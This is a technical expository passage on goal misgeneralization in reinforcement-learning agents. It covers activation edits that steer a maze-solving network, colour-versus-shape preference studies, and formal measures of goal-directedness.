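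A target can therefore have a high score even if the mouse rarely reaches it. If a target is 20 steps away, the mouse might take each of the 19 steps along its usual route to the corner with probability 0.95, and the one turn off that route with probability 0.01. The score would be 0.76, although the mouse almost never makes the turn it needs to reach the target. Scores need to be compared with those of the unedited network on the same squares.

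To test the edits, the team removed the cheese and tried to steer the mouse to every open square in turn. In 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited one activation in each of the eleven channels, using a smaller value, +1.0. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other circuits that respond to cheese and that they did not find.

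Retargeting works best for squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner. In the team's plot, the average score falls from about 0.9 on that route to below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off it, though at every distance it was higher with edits than without them. In many mazes, the mouse still went to the top right after an edit aimed at the bottom right, and in some the most probable path did not change. Turner guessed that in the largest mazes, edits to about eleven activations would succeed in 50 percent of attempts at the top-left corner and 14 percent at the bottom-right, but he had not measured either rate.

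Across 100 mazes, the average steering score fell as the mazes grew, perhaps because larger mazes contain more squares far from the corner route. The team had initially thought that the mouse was easier to steer in larger mazes.

The mouse treats real cheese far from the corner in much the same way. The edit seems to create an imaginary piece of cheese that the rest of the network handles as usual. The edit doesn't let the experimenter control how strongly the mouse is drawn to cheese relative to the corner.

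### A cheese vector and a top-right vector

The other edits change all 32,768 activations at once. To make the cheese vector, the team ran the network on a maze with the cheese and again with the cheese removed, both times with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. If there were only two activations, (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, the vector would be (3, 0). They then subtracted this fixed vector from the network's activations every time it chose a move in that maze.

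At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations for the same maze without cheese, so the effect there is guaranteed. It isn't guaranteed at other squares, because the activations change as the mouse moves while the vector stays the same. Even so, over 100 mazes the subtraction greatly lowered the probability that the mouse would turn toward the cheese at the decision square. Adding random numbers of similar size instead made the mouse's moves incoherent, so the cheese vector does more than disturb the network.

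Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. Three observations support this. The vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position, but it usually fails if the cheese is elsewhere. In two of the mazes in the paper, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaves like a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Adding the vector has no effect, as one would expect if the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal makes no difference. A third maze is evidence against the suggestion, because the mouse with the vector subtracted behaves differently there from a mouse with no cheese.

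Turner later made a vector for the top-right corner. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is drawn more strongly to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme top-right square of the grid. Turner therefore added such a path to a maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. (The formula in the paper's main text reverses the subtraction, but the appendix agrees with Turner's description.) When he added this vector, a mouse that used to settle in a dead end below the corner went all the way up.

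The vector often works in mazes other than the one it came from, though a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a large one. Changing the vector's strength has little effect over a wide range. At ten times the strength, the mouse's moves were still roughly sensible, but at twenty times it went down and to the left.

Subtracting the top-right vector does not make the mouse avoid the corner, so the two vectors have opposite patterns:

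| | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese vector | almost no effect | mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Top-right vector | mouse goes further toward the corner | almost no effect |

Turner wrote that he did not know why. One possible explanation covers both rows. The test mazes contain cheese, so subtracting the cheese vector removes a signal the network already has, and adding it only duplicates that signal. Most of the mazes have no corridor to the extreme corner, so adding the top-right vector supplies a missing signal, and subtracting it has nothing to remove. If this is right, adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should attract the mouse, and subtracting the top-right vector in a maze with the corridor should weaken the pull toward the corner. The paper reports neither test, but editing channel 55 did attract the mouse in mazes without cheese, which fits this explanation.

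Turner also found an exception in at least one maze, where adding the cheese vector made the network trained on the 6×6 region more likely to seek the cheese even though the cheese was already in view. That network must still have been able to respond to a stronger signal.

Before trying the cheese vector on the networks trained with the other 14 regions, Turner gave an 80 percent chance that it would visibly work for at least 7 of them. It worked for nearly all of them, so the method does not depend on a peculiarity of the 5×5 network. The result for the 2×2 network is ambiguous because that mouse rarely goes for cheese, and the edit was less clean for the 14×14 network. The 1×1 network had no cheese-seeking to remove.

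Adding the top-right vector and subtracting the cheese vector at the same time produced both effects. This surprised the team, who had expected the two changes to interfere. The result suggests that the responses to cheese and to the corner are at least partly separate at this layer, as the disposition bundle reading implies. A single planner that weighs two targets would also produce this result if the edits changed only its inputs.

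### Channels that point up and right

Betley (2023), in *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, looked for the source of the misgeneralization in the last convolutional layer, which feeds the fully connected layers that compute the move. He drew two mazes that differ in the position of one wall, so that the way to the cheese is up in one and right in the other. He then looked for the channels whose activations differed most between the two, and channel 121 stood out. In rotated versions of the mazes, its activations summed to more than 35 when the way to the cheese was up, and to less than 11 otherwise.

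Betley then placed the mouse on the decision square of 25×25 mazes and kept those in which channel 121 summed to more than 30. He compared 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere:

| When channel 121 is high | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese is up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The mouse's likeliest move is up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

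The mouse follows the channel in both columns, but outside the training region the channel usually points to the corner. Channel 73 shows almost the same pattern for moves to the right. Betley warns that the contrast may be exaggerated, since he did not control for the fact that decision squares in the training mazes tend to be closer to both the cheese and the corner.

To test whether channel 121 causes the upward moves, he set it to zero in 15×15 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the mouse seldom needs to go up. The mouse found the cheese in 52 percent of 1,000 mazes, compared with 40 percent before the edit. In 157 mazes only the edited network succeeded, and in 35 only the original did, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The edit doesn't repair the agent, though, because removing an upward push would presumably hurt when the cheese is at the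 top.

Betley proposes that many separate components each push for a particular move, and that the last layers add up the pushes. On this account, the mouse goes to the cheese when the pushes toward it are stronger in total than the other pushes. He guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner, then learned to go to the cheese, and still had part of the old tendency when training stopped. A commenter said this was close to shard theory.

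However, channel 121 may only reflect a decision made in earlier layers. In the training region, the channel almost always points to the cheese rather than the corner, so it is not a fixed pointer to the corner. It may mean "up" for whichever target was selected earlier. In that case, the misgeneralization happens in the earlier layers, and the channel works correctly in both columns of the table.

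An edit to channel 55 could help distinguish between these possibilities. If adding false cheese to that channel makes the mouse turn and also changes channel 121, the choice of target affects channel 121. The experimenter could then trace the layers in between to find where the corner's influence outweighs the cheese's. Betley's post does not include this test, but it does show that no single channel is decisive. When he set 16 important channels to zero in one maze, the arrows changed a great deal, but the mouse would still have reached the cheese.

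### Knowing where the cheese is, or wanting it

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation". A commenter on their forum post asked why it was not the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, one expects the agent's model of its location to change first. The objection is serious because a mouse that avoided cheese would also need to know where the cheese was, and might have the same channel.

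Grietzer answered that the cheese-tracking channels are not interchangeable. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 seems to attract the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. He took each channel to be a gate for a slightly different computation that encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. The evidence was preliminary, and the team said they did not yet understand how the later layers use any of these channels. The different effects would also be compatible with the channels encoding a belief about where the cheese is, since later layers might use the same location information for several purposes.

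Another member of the team answered more generally that a motivation has to be made of parts that are not themselves motivations, so someone can always look closely at one part and ask where the wanting is. On this view, "cheese-seeking motivation" means the whole chain of computation that draws the mouse to a place that moves with the cheese, and channel 55 is part of that chain.

The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simpler parts, but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In an agent that makes complicated plans, editing a belief doesn't reliably change the kind of thing the agent does. If someone wants to bake a cake and we convince them that the shop is closed, they may go to another shop, borrow some eggs or give up. Editing what they want would change the whole pattern of behavior. The team member agreed, and said that controlling advanced systems in this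 way was not the main purpose of the work.

For the maze network, the two descriptions lead to different predictions. An edit to the mouse's belief about where the cheese is should change where it goes to get cheese, but not how far it will detour. An edit to its desire for cheese should change how far it will detour, wherever the cheese is. On the published evidence, the cheese edits look more like changes of belief. The mouse ignores false cheese far from the corner, as it does real cheese. The cheese vector stops working when the cheese is more than a couple of squares from its original place, but a mouse that had stopped wanting cheese should ignore it everywhere.

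The top-right vector is harder to classify as an edit to a desire or to a belief. It carries over between mazes, as an edit to a desire should, but the top-right corner is in much the same place in every maze, so an edit to a belief about its location would carry over too.

Further training could provide a sharper test. One could train the network on mazes where touching the cheese costs reward, until the mouse avoids it, and then look at channel 55 again. If the channel still followed the cheese and a false signal there now repelled the mouse, it would carry the location, and the attraction would depend on the later layers. Another test would be to look for an edit that makes the mouse detour further for cheese at every position in the maze. Mini and colleagues report neither. (Whether a network without memory can have beliefs or desires at all is a question for a later section.)

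Trim and Grayston describe a case in which cheese influenced the network's moves but the mouse didn't pursue it. They used saliency maps, which show which parts of the maze influence the network's moves, as the attribution maps did for the CoinRun critic. In one maze, the mouse stood at equal distances from the cheese and the corner. The map was bright near the cheese, yet the mouse moved toward the corner. They wondered whether it was going to the corner as a step toward the cheese. But when they placed it in the corner, with a straightforward path to cheese on the left, it went left with a probability of less than 10 percent and down with a probability of about 51 percent. These are single mazes, and a saliency map can show that cheese influences a move without showing in which direction.

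### An agent that has to choose its next target

When an agent collects only one kind of object, a signal for "cheese is here" and a signal for "go here" nearly always coincide. A later study used Heist, another Procgen game, to separate them. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, examines a smaller network trained on this game. The agent collects a blue, a green and a red key in that order to open locks, then takes a gem. All the objects may be on the screen at once, so the network has to represent which object comes next and where each one is.

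The thesis used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict a given fact from a layer's activations. In the third convolutional layer, probes identified the current target with 99.3 percent accuracy but the direction to move with only 63.6 percent. In the second fully connected layer, accuracy fell to 76.8 percent for the target and rose to 67.3 percent for the direction. So information about the target appears earlier in the network than most of the information about how to reach it.

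The study found that the same channels respond to all four objects, at different strengths, and found no equivalent of the cheese-tracking channels. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer could therefore redirect the agent. In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the unedited agent took the blue key first in 93 percent of runs. With 4.8 added to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer, the agent took the green key first in 94 percent of runs. Edits to the same layer made it take the red key first in at most 52 percent.

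This looks more like an edit to a goal than anything in Maze, since every object stays where it was and the agent goes for a different one. But under the study's explanation, the edit could again have changed a belief instead. Strong negative activations mark the regions the agent has yet to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects each object. Adding a constant makes the activations resemble those of a later stage in the game, when the blue key is already gone. If the agent wrongly registered the blue key as collected, it would go for the green one even though its goal had not changed.

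In another test in the thesis, setting the activations to zero in chosen regions made the agent avoid those regions, whichever object lay there. The signal therefore seems to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects.

The thesis also warns that edits may work through a different mechanism than the network normally uses. Most of its successful edits to single locations needed values above the 99.9th percentile of ordinary activations. The same caution applies to the +5.5 in channel 55, since the team chose that value for its effect on the mouse. Setting regions to zero gives better evidence because zero is within the normal range. Swapping activations between mazes has the same advantage for the maze network, since the network itself produced every inserted activation.

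## Choosing between objects when location gives no clue

In the coin and cheese experiments, the agent could have learned to seek either a place or an object. If the rewarded object can appear anywhere during training, no place predicts the reward, and the agent has to recognise the object by its appearance. An experimenter can then replace it with two new objects that each share one feature with it, to see which one the agent goes to.

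### A yellow gem or a red line

In 2021, Koch and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with a yellow gem in a random place, then tested it in mazes with a yellow star and a red gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise almost always went to the star. In the 2022 version, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on a yellow line and tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89 percent of cases (n = 102).

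Both results favour colour over shape, but when Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tried to reproduce the second in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, they found it weaker than it looks. The game draws its picture at 512 by 512 pixels, then shrinks it to the agent's 64 by 64. Each square of a large maze then measures only two or three pixels a side. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

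The 89 percent still suggests a strong preference for the gem, but the baseline to compare it with is nearer 65 percent than 50. This is a rough estimate that assumes the two objects disappear independently. An agent with no preference would go to the visible object if it saw only one, and pick at random if it saw both or neither. It would see only the gem in 40 percent of levels and only the line in 10 percent, so it would take the gem 65 percent of the time. An agent that always went for a visible gem would take it about 85 percent of the time.

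### Too many keys

Koch and colleagues also ran Barnett's keys-and-chests test, in which only opening chests earns a reward and each chest uses up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and the test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the trained agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Koch and colleagues described its behavioural objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. An objective of collecting all the keys and then opening the chests would also fit much of this behaviour.

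Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in the top-right corner of the screen. An agent that wanted to own many keys would gain nothing by fetching keys it already had. The agent may have mistaken the icons for keys in the maze, or it may have tended to approach anything that looks like a key. The videos don't show which, but they suggest that its behaviour depended more on what a key looks like than on how many keys it held.

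### Which colour the network reads

To study the choice between colour and shape in many agents, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler maze. It was always 5×5 and had no dead ends, so one object could not block the way to the other. The lines and gems had matching pure colours, and touching either one ended the run. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed and tested each on 1,000 new levels. They used an invisible object to measure how often an agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident, and found that it happens in about 20 percent of runs. They therefore treated an 80 percent choice rate as a full preference.

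Most agents trained on a yellow line strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in 2022, and several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem.

The explanation they propose lies in the image encoding. The picture reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue light. Yellow is full red plus full green, with no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by reading the red grid alone or the green grid alone, and the training reward is the same either way. On a black background, the test objects would appear to such agents as follows:

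| Objects in the test | Agent that reads only red | Agent that reads only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line and yellow gem | sees both | sees only the gem |
| Green line and yellow gem | sees only the gem | sees both |
| Red line and green line | sees only the red line | sees only the green line |

An agent that sees both objects should take the line, since it has the familiar shape. It would then seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in another, although its way of finding objects had not changed.

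If this is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Across 100 agents trained on black backgrounds, the first preference explained 56 percent of the variance in the second, which supports the account but leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it responded to shape as well as to green. With the game's usual textured backgrounds, agents tended to prefer the green line to the red one, perhaps because the textures don't contain the three colours equally.

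One result contradicts the simple version of the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, and expected no ambiguity because that line shows up in only one grid. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split roughly evenly, which the researchers could not explain. Other tests suggested that these agents avoided green and blue lines, possibly because they took them for walls. A yellow line also shows up in the green grid, so the same avoidance might have driven some agents to the gem.

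Changing only the random seed changed the agents' preferences, so the 2022 result could have come out differently. Among 512 agents trained on a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while staying highly capable. A researcher who had trained only that agent would have drawn an unusual conclusion about what such training produces.

### 276 pairs of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (May 2026) extended the method from a few pairs of objects to hundreds, and from one training task to two in a row. Their mazes are 8×8 grids in which each square has a 20 percent chance of being a wall. They discard any maze with an unreachable open square. The goal object is a cross, plus, diamond or ring in black, red or blue, giving 12 possible goals. The agent gets +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other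 step, and the episode stops after 200 steps.

The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. They left out blue goals in the second stage because they expected them to work like red ones. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. For later analyses, they added 190 agents that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

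The test added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Four colours and six shapes make 24 objects, or 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, 27,600 in total, and the researchers recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither. Nothing in training had rewarded a consistent order among these objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically.

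### One score per object

Brown and Young asked whether a single number for each object could predict an agent's choices. If the objects A and B have scores *s*_A and *s*_B, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

The odds of choosing one object over another depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose an agent picks a red cross over a blue cross in 75 percent of runs (odds of 3 to 1), and the blue cross over a red ring in 67 percent (2 to 1). Under the formula, these odds multiply, so the agent should pick the red cross over the red ring at odds of 6 to 1, or in 86 percent of runs. Scores of 0 for the ring, 0.69 for the blue cross and 1.79 for the red cross give all three percentages.

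An experimenter could therefore fit the scores on the first two pairs and use the third as a test. If the agent mostly took the ring in the third pair, its choices would be circular, and no set of scores could describe them. If it took the red cross over the ring in only 70 percent of runs, its order of preference would be consistent, but the formula would overstate how strongly it preferred the cross.

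Brown and Young ran this test on the 276 pairs with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, predicted the remaining quarter, and repeated this until they had predicted every pair. They treated "neither object" as another competitor with a fixed score of zero. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73 percent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 points on average.

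Some of the remaining errors are probably noise. If an agent had no preference between two objects and always reached one of them, then with 100 episodes per pair, chance would produce a gap of 10 points or more in over a third of pairs. Those pairs would pass the filter, and no score could predict which object the agent reached more often.

### Earlier goals leave a trace

Brown and Young found that agents trained on one goal and then another still preferred features of the first goal. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross went for crosses, but it also strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on the red cross. The same pattern held on average across the two-stage agents.

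The second-stage mazes in this analysis never contained the old goal, so an agent that still responded to blue diamonds lost no reward. Similarly, a mouse that headed for the corner lost almost no reward while the cheese was near that corner. The trace may persist because nothing in the second stage corrected it.

When an agent was trained on two goals in turn and the goals shared a feature, it came to value the shared feature more but the new feature only weakly. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

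To explain this, Brown and Young built a model they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten hidden numbers, matching the total number of colours and shapes. An object's value is the sum of a contribution from its colour and one from its shape. To simulate each stage of training, the model raises the goal object's value until it approaches a target, then starts the next stage from the resulting hidden numbers.

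A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the findings follow. Let the target be 2, and let colour and shape always rise by the same amount:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the red cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because red already counts for 1. Only 1 more is needed, and it is split between red and the cross shape. Red ends up stronger than after either stage alone, and the cross ends up weaker than after training on the red cross alone. The diamond keeps its value because the second stage doesn't involve it. Theories of animal conditioning predict a similar effect, called blocking, in which an animal learns little about a new signal that accompanies one it already associates with the reward.

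The full model lets features differ in how fast they gain value, and lets training on one feature raise or lower the value of another. It has 57 parameters, shared by all 298 agents. Using only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 79 percent of the pairs that were not near-ties. A version that considered only the last training stage was right for 72 percent. A version that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model, so the order of training affects the choices only a little overall.

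### Why shape won here and colour in 2022

On average, the agents in this study generalised by shape more than by colour, the opposite of the 2022 result. Brown and Young attribute this to the known bias of convolutional networks toward shape. But the 2022 agent was also a convolutional network, so that bias alone can't explain the difference.

Object size probably matters. Each square in the 8×8 mazes is 16 by 16 pixels in the image the agent receives. In the 2022 mazes, where squares could be as small as two or three pixels a side, a visible object might be only one to four coloured pixels. At that size, a line and a gem are hard to tell apart by shape, but yellow is still recognisable.

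Objects in the 5×5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek were large enough for their shapes to show, and many agents there still took the gem. The backgrounds may explain this. On a black background, a red line appears only in the red grid and a green line only in the green grid, so an agent that reads one grid cannot carry the shape over from one colour to the other. Brown and Young's open squares can't be black, because black objects have to show up on them. If they are white, a red object appears as a dark silhouette in the green and blue grids, and a blue object does so in the red and green grids. A red cross and a blue cross would then look identical in the green grid, and a network reading that grid would generalise by shape automatically.

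The networks also differ. The 2022 agent had 15 convolutional layers, while Brown and Young's has three, the first with filters 8 pixels wide. Because the studies differ in all these ways at once, the cause remains a guess. Training the same network on black and on white backgrounds would be an easy way to check the explanation based on colour grids.

The preference for shape over colour is also only an average. In Brown and Young's fitted model, the cross generalises most strongly (8.9 on the model's scale), followed by the ring and the plus (6.1 each), blue (4.8), red (4.5), the diamond (3.5) and black (1.6), the weakest of the trained features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. The 2022 question of whether agents prefer colour or shape may therefore have no general answer. Each of Brown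 and Young's agents comes from a single random seed, so their averages are more reliable than any one agent's preferences.

### What consistent choices are evidence for

The scores make "preference" a useful description of these agents, because someone who has seen an agent choose between some pairs of objects can predict its choices between others, including objects with colours and shapes it never saw in training. An agent that had lost its competence would be less predictable.

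Consistent choices between objects are weak evidence that the agent has an explicit goal, because a few feature weights are enough to produce them. Suppose the network's response to an object is the strength of its colour plus the strength of its shape, and the agent tends to move toward whichever object produces the stronger response. Its choices will then follow a consistent order even if it has no explicit goal.

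Brown and Young's own figures show how far such weights go. They measured how badly each description fits the observed choices, with lower numbers meaning a better fit:

| Description of each agent | Mismatch with observed choices |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for all outcomes | 0.368 |
| Ten numbers, one per colour or shape | 0.125 |
| 24 numbers, one per object | 0.092 |

The ten feature weights give about 88 percent of the improvement that comes from scoring every object separately. Most of the pattern in an agent's choices therefore comes from adding a weight for an object's colour to a weight for its shape. The rest could come from combinations, such as a preference for red crosses beyond the agent's preferences for red and for crosses.

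The test would also miss the kind of dependence on circumstances that Mini and colleagues found in the mouse. Each of the 100 episodes for a pair takes place in a new maze, with the objects in random positions. An agent that took the nearer object, with a slight preference for crosses, would change its choice from maze to maze and still produce steady averages. The scores would then reflect that preference but not distance, the more important influence.

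The same data could test this if the researchers kept the position of each object. They could fit the scores separately for episodes in which the higher-scoring object was nearer and episodes in which it was further away. They could also measure how many extra steps an agent takes to reach that object. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so for a planner with a fixed value for each object, the number of extra steps should depend mainly on the difference between the two values. If agents walked much further for a cross than for a blue object with the same score, the scores would not be values that agents weigh against the step penalty.

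## Formal measures of whether behaviour is goal-directed

Brown and Young showed that a few fixed preferences can predict which object an agent takes. They did not test whether a goal predicts an agent's individual moves better than a rule that doesn't refer to any outcome. Langosco and colleagues had already included that comparison in their 2022 formal definition of goal misgeneralization, borrowing it from *Agents and Devices* (2018) by Orseau, McGill and Legg.

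### Two ways to predict a run

Orseau and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that we can describe a system by its mechanism or by what it tries to bring about, and should use whichever description predicts it more easily. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than the assumption that it wants to reach the ground. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of its weights.

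They call a system described by its goal an agent, and one described by its reactions a device. (Since "agent" otherwise means the trained network, "goal description" and "device description" are clearer names.) Each description has to predict a trajectory τ, the record of what the system observed and did in one run. A goal or a rule picked in hindsight would fit too easily, so each side spreads its bets over many candidates:

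*p*_goal(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*), summed over reward functions *R*

*p*_dev(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*), summed over fixed policies *d*

The weights η are the probabilities that the experimenter gives the candidates in advance. If the two descriptions start with equal odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(goal | τ) = *p*_goal(τ) / (*p*_goal(τ) + *p*_dev(τ)).

Under the 2022 definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment and *p*_goal is larger than *p*_dev on average over its runs there. The reward functions that best predict those runs are then the most likely behavioural objectives.

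### The gridworld table

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20×20 grid maze, using four kinds of scripted walker rather than a trained network. Each walker starts from a random square. Two take the shortest path to the original goal square, one while the goal is still there and one after it has moved. A third makes random moves for 50 steps, unless it comes across a memorised path, which it then follows. The last always takes the shortest path to the real goal.

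| Walker | −ln *p*_goal | −ln *p*_dev | Published P(goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Lower numbers mean better predictions. For the misgeneralizing walker the gap is 15.9, so the goal description makes its walk e^15.9, or about 8 million, times as likely as the device description does. With equal starting odds, P(goal) is close to 1. For the capability failure the gap is 3 in the other direction, so the ratio is e^−3, or 0.050, and P(goal) is 0.050/1.050, or about 0.047. The published 0.0674 requires a gap of 2.63, which is possible if 72 and 69 are rounded.

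In the second verdict, the device description won only because the goal description did slightly worse than guessing. Giving each of four moves an equal chance scores 50 × ln 4, or 69.3, over 50 steps. The device description did no better than that, and no device rule explained the walk.

The sizes of the other numbers also deserve little weight. According to the paper's appendix, the first two walkers take the same shortest paths to the same square, and nothing there explains why one scores 5.7 and the other 14.1.

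### What the experimenter puts in

The candidate rewards include one for reaching each accessible square, so "go to the old square" is already a candidate before the test starts. The device candidates' only input is whether the square ahead is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. Because position isn't part of that input, no such device can reliably follow a winding route to a fixed square from anywhere in the maze. The goal candidates do have their position as input. A walker that takes the shortest path to the old square therefore counts as goal-directed almost by construction.

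The number of candidate goals matters too. Suppose a mouse walks ten steps up a straight corridor to its closed end. Orseau and colleagues assume that a goal-directed walker makes a best move with probability 1 − ε, and they average over all values of ε from 0 to 1. If each of the ten moves is the only best one at its step, the average of (1 − ε)^10 is 1/11. Their device reacts to the square ahead and its own last move, which are the same at every step here. Averaged over all possible reactions, the probability of ten identical moves is 6/(11 × 12 × 13), or 1/286.

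| Equally weighted goals | *p*_goal | *p*_dev | P(goal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, as in the 2018 gridworld | 1/44 | 1/286 | 87% |
| 400, one per square of a 20×20 grid | 1/4,400 | 1/286 | 6% |

The figures leave out the small contributions from other goals. The mouse does the same thing in both rows, and only the experimenter's list differs.

Allowing a richer set of devices can also change whether the behaviour counts as goal-directed. One such device looks up its move in a table with one entry per square. The first time the mouse visits a square, the device gives the mouse's move a probability of 1/4. After nine visits with the same move, it gives that move a probability of 10/13 on the tenth. On a single walk it predicts the moves much worse than the goal description does, but over many walks to the same corner it predicts them nearly as well. Orseau and colleagues also consider allowing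 all computable programs as devices, weighted by their length. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so the advantage of the goal description can never exceed the number of bits needed to write down the planner.

Another choice is whether the goal may change partway through. In one of their examples, the walker heads for a magenta balloon, then turns toward a green one. The device description scores 64.5, while the goal description scores 92.1 if the goal must stay the same and 30.3 if it may switch occasionally. Langosco and colleagues did not allow switching, so a mouse that set off for the corner and then turned back for nearby cheese could count as a device under their measure, even though it pursued both competently.

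Orseau and colleagues' test classes a walker that turns right whenever it meets a wall as a device, by 20.1 against 45.6, although an observer might say that it wants to avoid walls. "Press right, and jump if something is in the way" is much the same kind of rule. If the device candidates could see obstacles, the test might class the CoinRun agent as a device too, and running past the coin would then not be goal misgeneralization under the formal definition. The definition sorts low-reward policies into only two classes, so the CoinRun agent, despite its skill, would be in the same class as an agent that dies or wanders.

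Langosco and colleagues concede that it is hard to choose a useful prior over objectives and that computing the mixtures soon becomes intractable in large, complex environments. They used them only in the gridworld. For CoinRun and Maze, they relied on videos, outcome counts and the passable wall to argue for a plausible objective.

### A score instead of a contest

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, drop the devices and compare a goal with random guessing. They first build a model of a noisy pursuer of some utility function *U*. For a single decision, the model chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility of the move). At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it more and more reliably picks the best move. The score, called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

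MEG = max over β of the average of [ln *p*_β(move) − ln(1/number of moves)],

where the average runs over the moves that the real policy makes. In a longer task, the scores of the separate decisions add up.

The paper's example is a mouse that chooses between left and right, with cheese on a random side, and goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model gives that choice a probability of 80 percent, so its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19, and a mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69.

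A similar corridor can stand in for CoinRun. The character starts in the middle, chooses left or right once, and goes right 95 percent of the time wherever the coin is. Its moves can be scored against two goals:

| Where the coin lies | Score against "coin" | Score against "right end" |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, as in training | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Always left | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Left or right, equal chance | 0 | 0.49 |

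The two goals coincide in the first row. The last row gives the desired result, since the character reaches the coin only half the time and no coin-seeking model predicts its behaviour better than guessing. The middle row is misleading, because the character misses the coin 95 percent of the time and a model with a negative β, which avoids the coin, predicts that well. MacDermott and colleagues note that such scores could be given a minus sign, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity. An experimenter using the unsigned version would need to vary which side the coin is on.

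The score of 0.49 for the right end doesn't show that anything inside the network aims at it, because a policy that always presses right gets the same score. MacDermott and colleagues warn that any deterministic policy scores the maximum if the goal can be defined by the policy's own actions, and in this corridor pressing right is nearly the same as reaching the right end.

Now suppose the character responds weakly to the coin, going right 95 percent of the time when the coin is on the right and 55 percent when it is on the left. This behaviour scores 0.13 against "right end" and 0.08 against "coin". A utility function that assigns 1.57 to the right end and 1.37 to the coin reproduces both percentages exactly at β = 1 and scores 0.25, the highest possible score for this behaviour. That score fits a network that weighs two goals and a network with two separate tendencies whose effects add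 up equally well.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a policy's moves affect a target only through some intermediate variable, the policy scores at least as high against the best-fitting goal about that variable as against the best-fitting goal about the target. In training, the character gets the coin by arriving at a particular place, so even an agent that sought coins would look at least as goal-directed toward places as toward coins. The theorem no longer applies once the coin moves and the agent can see it, because the coin's position then influences both the moves and the outcome.

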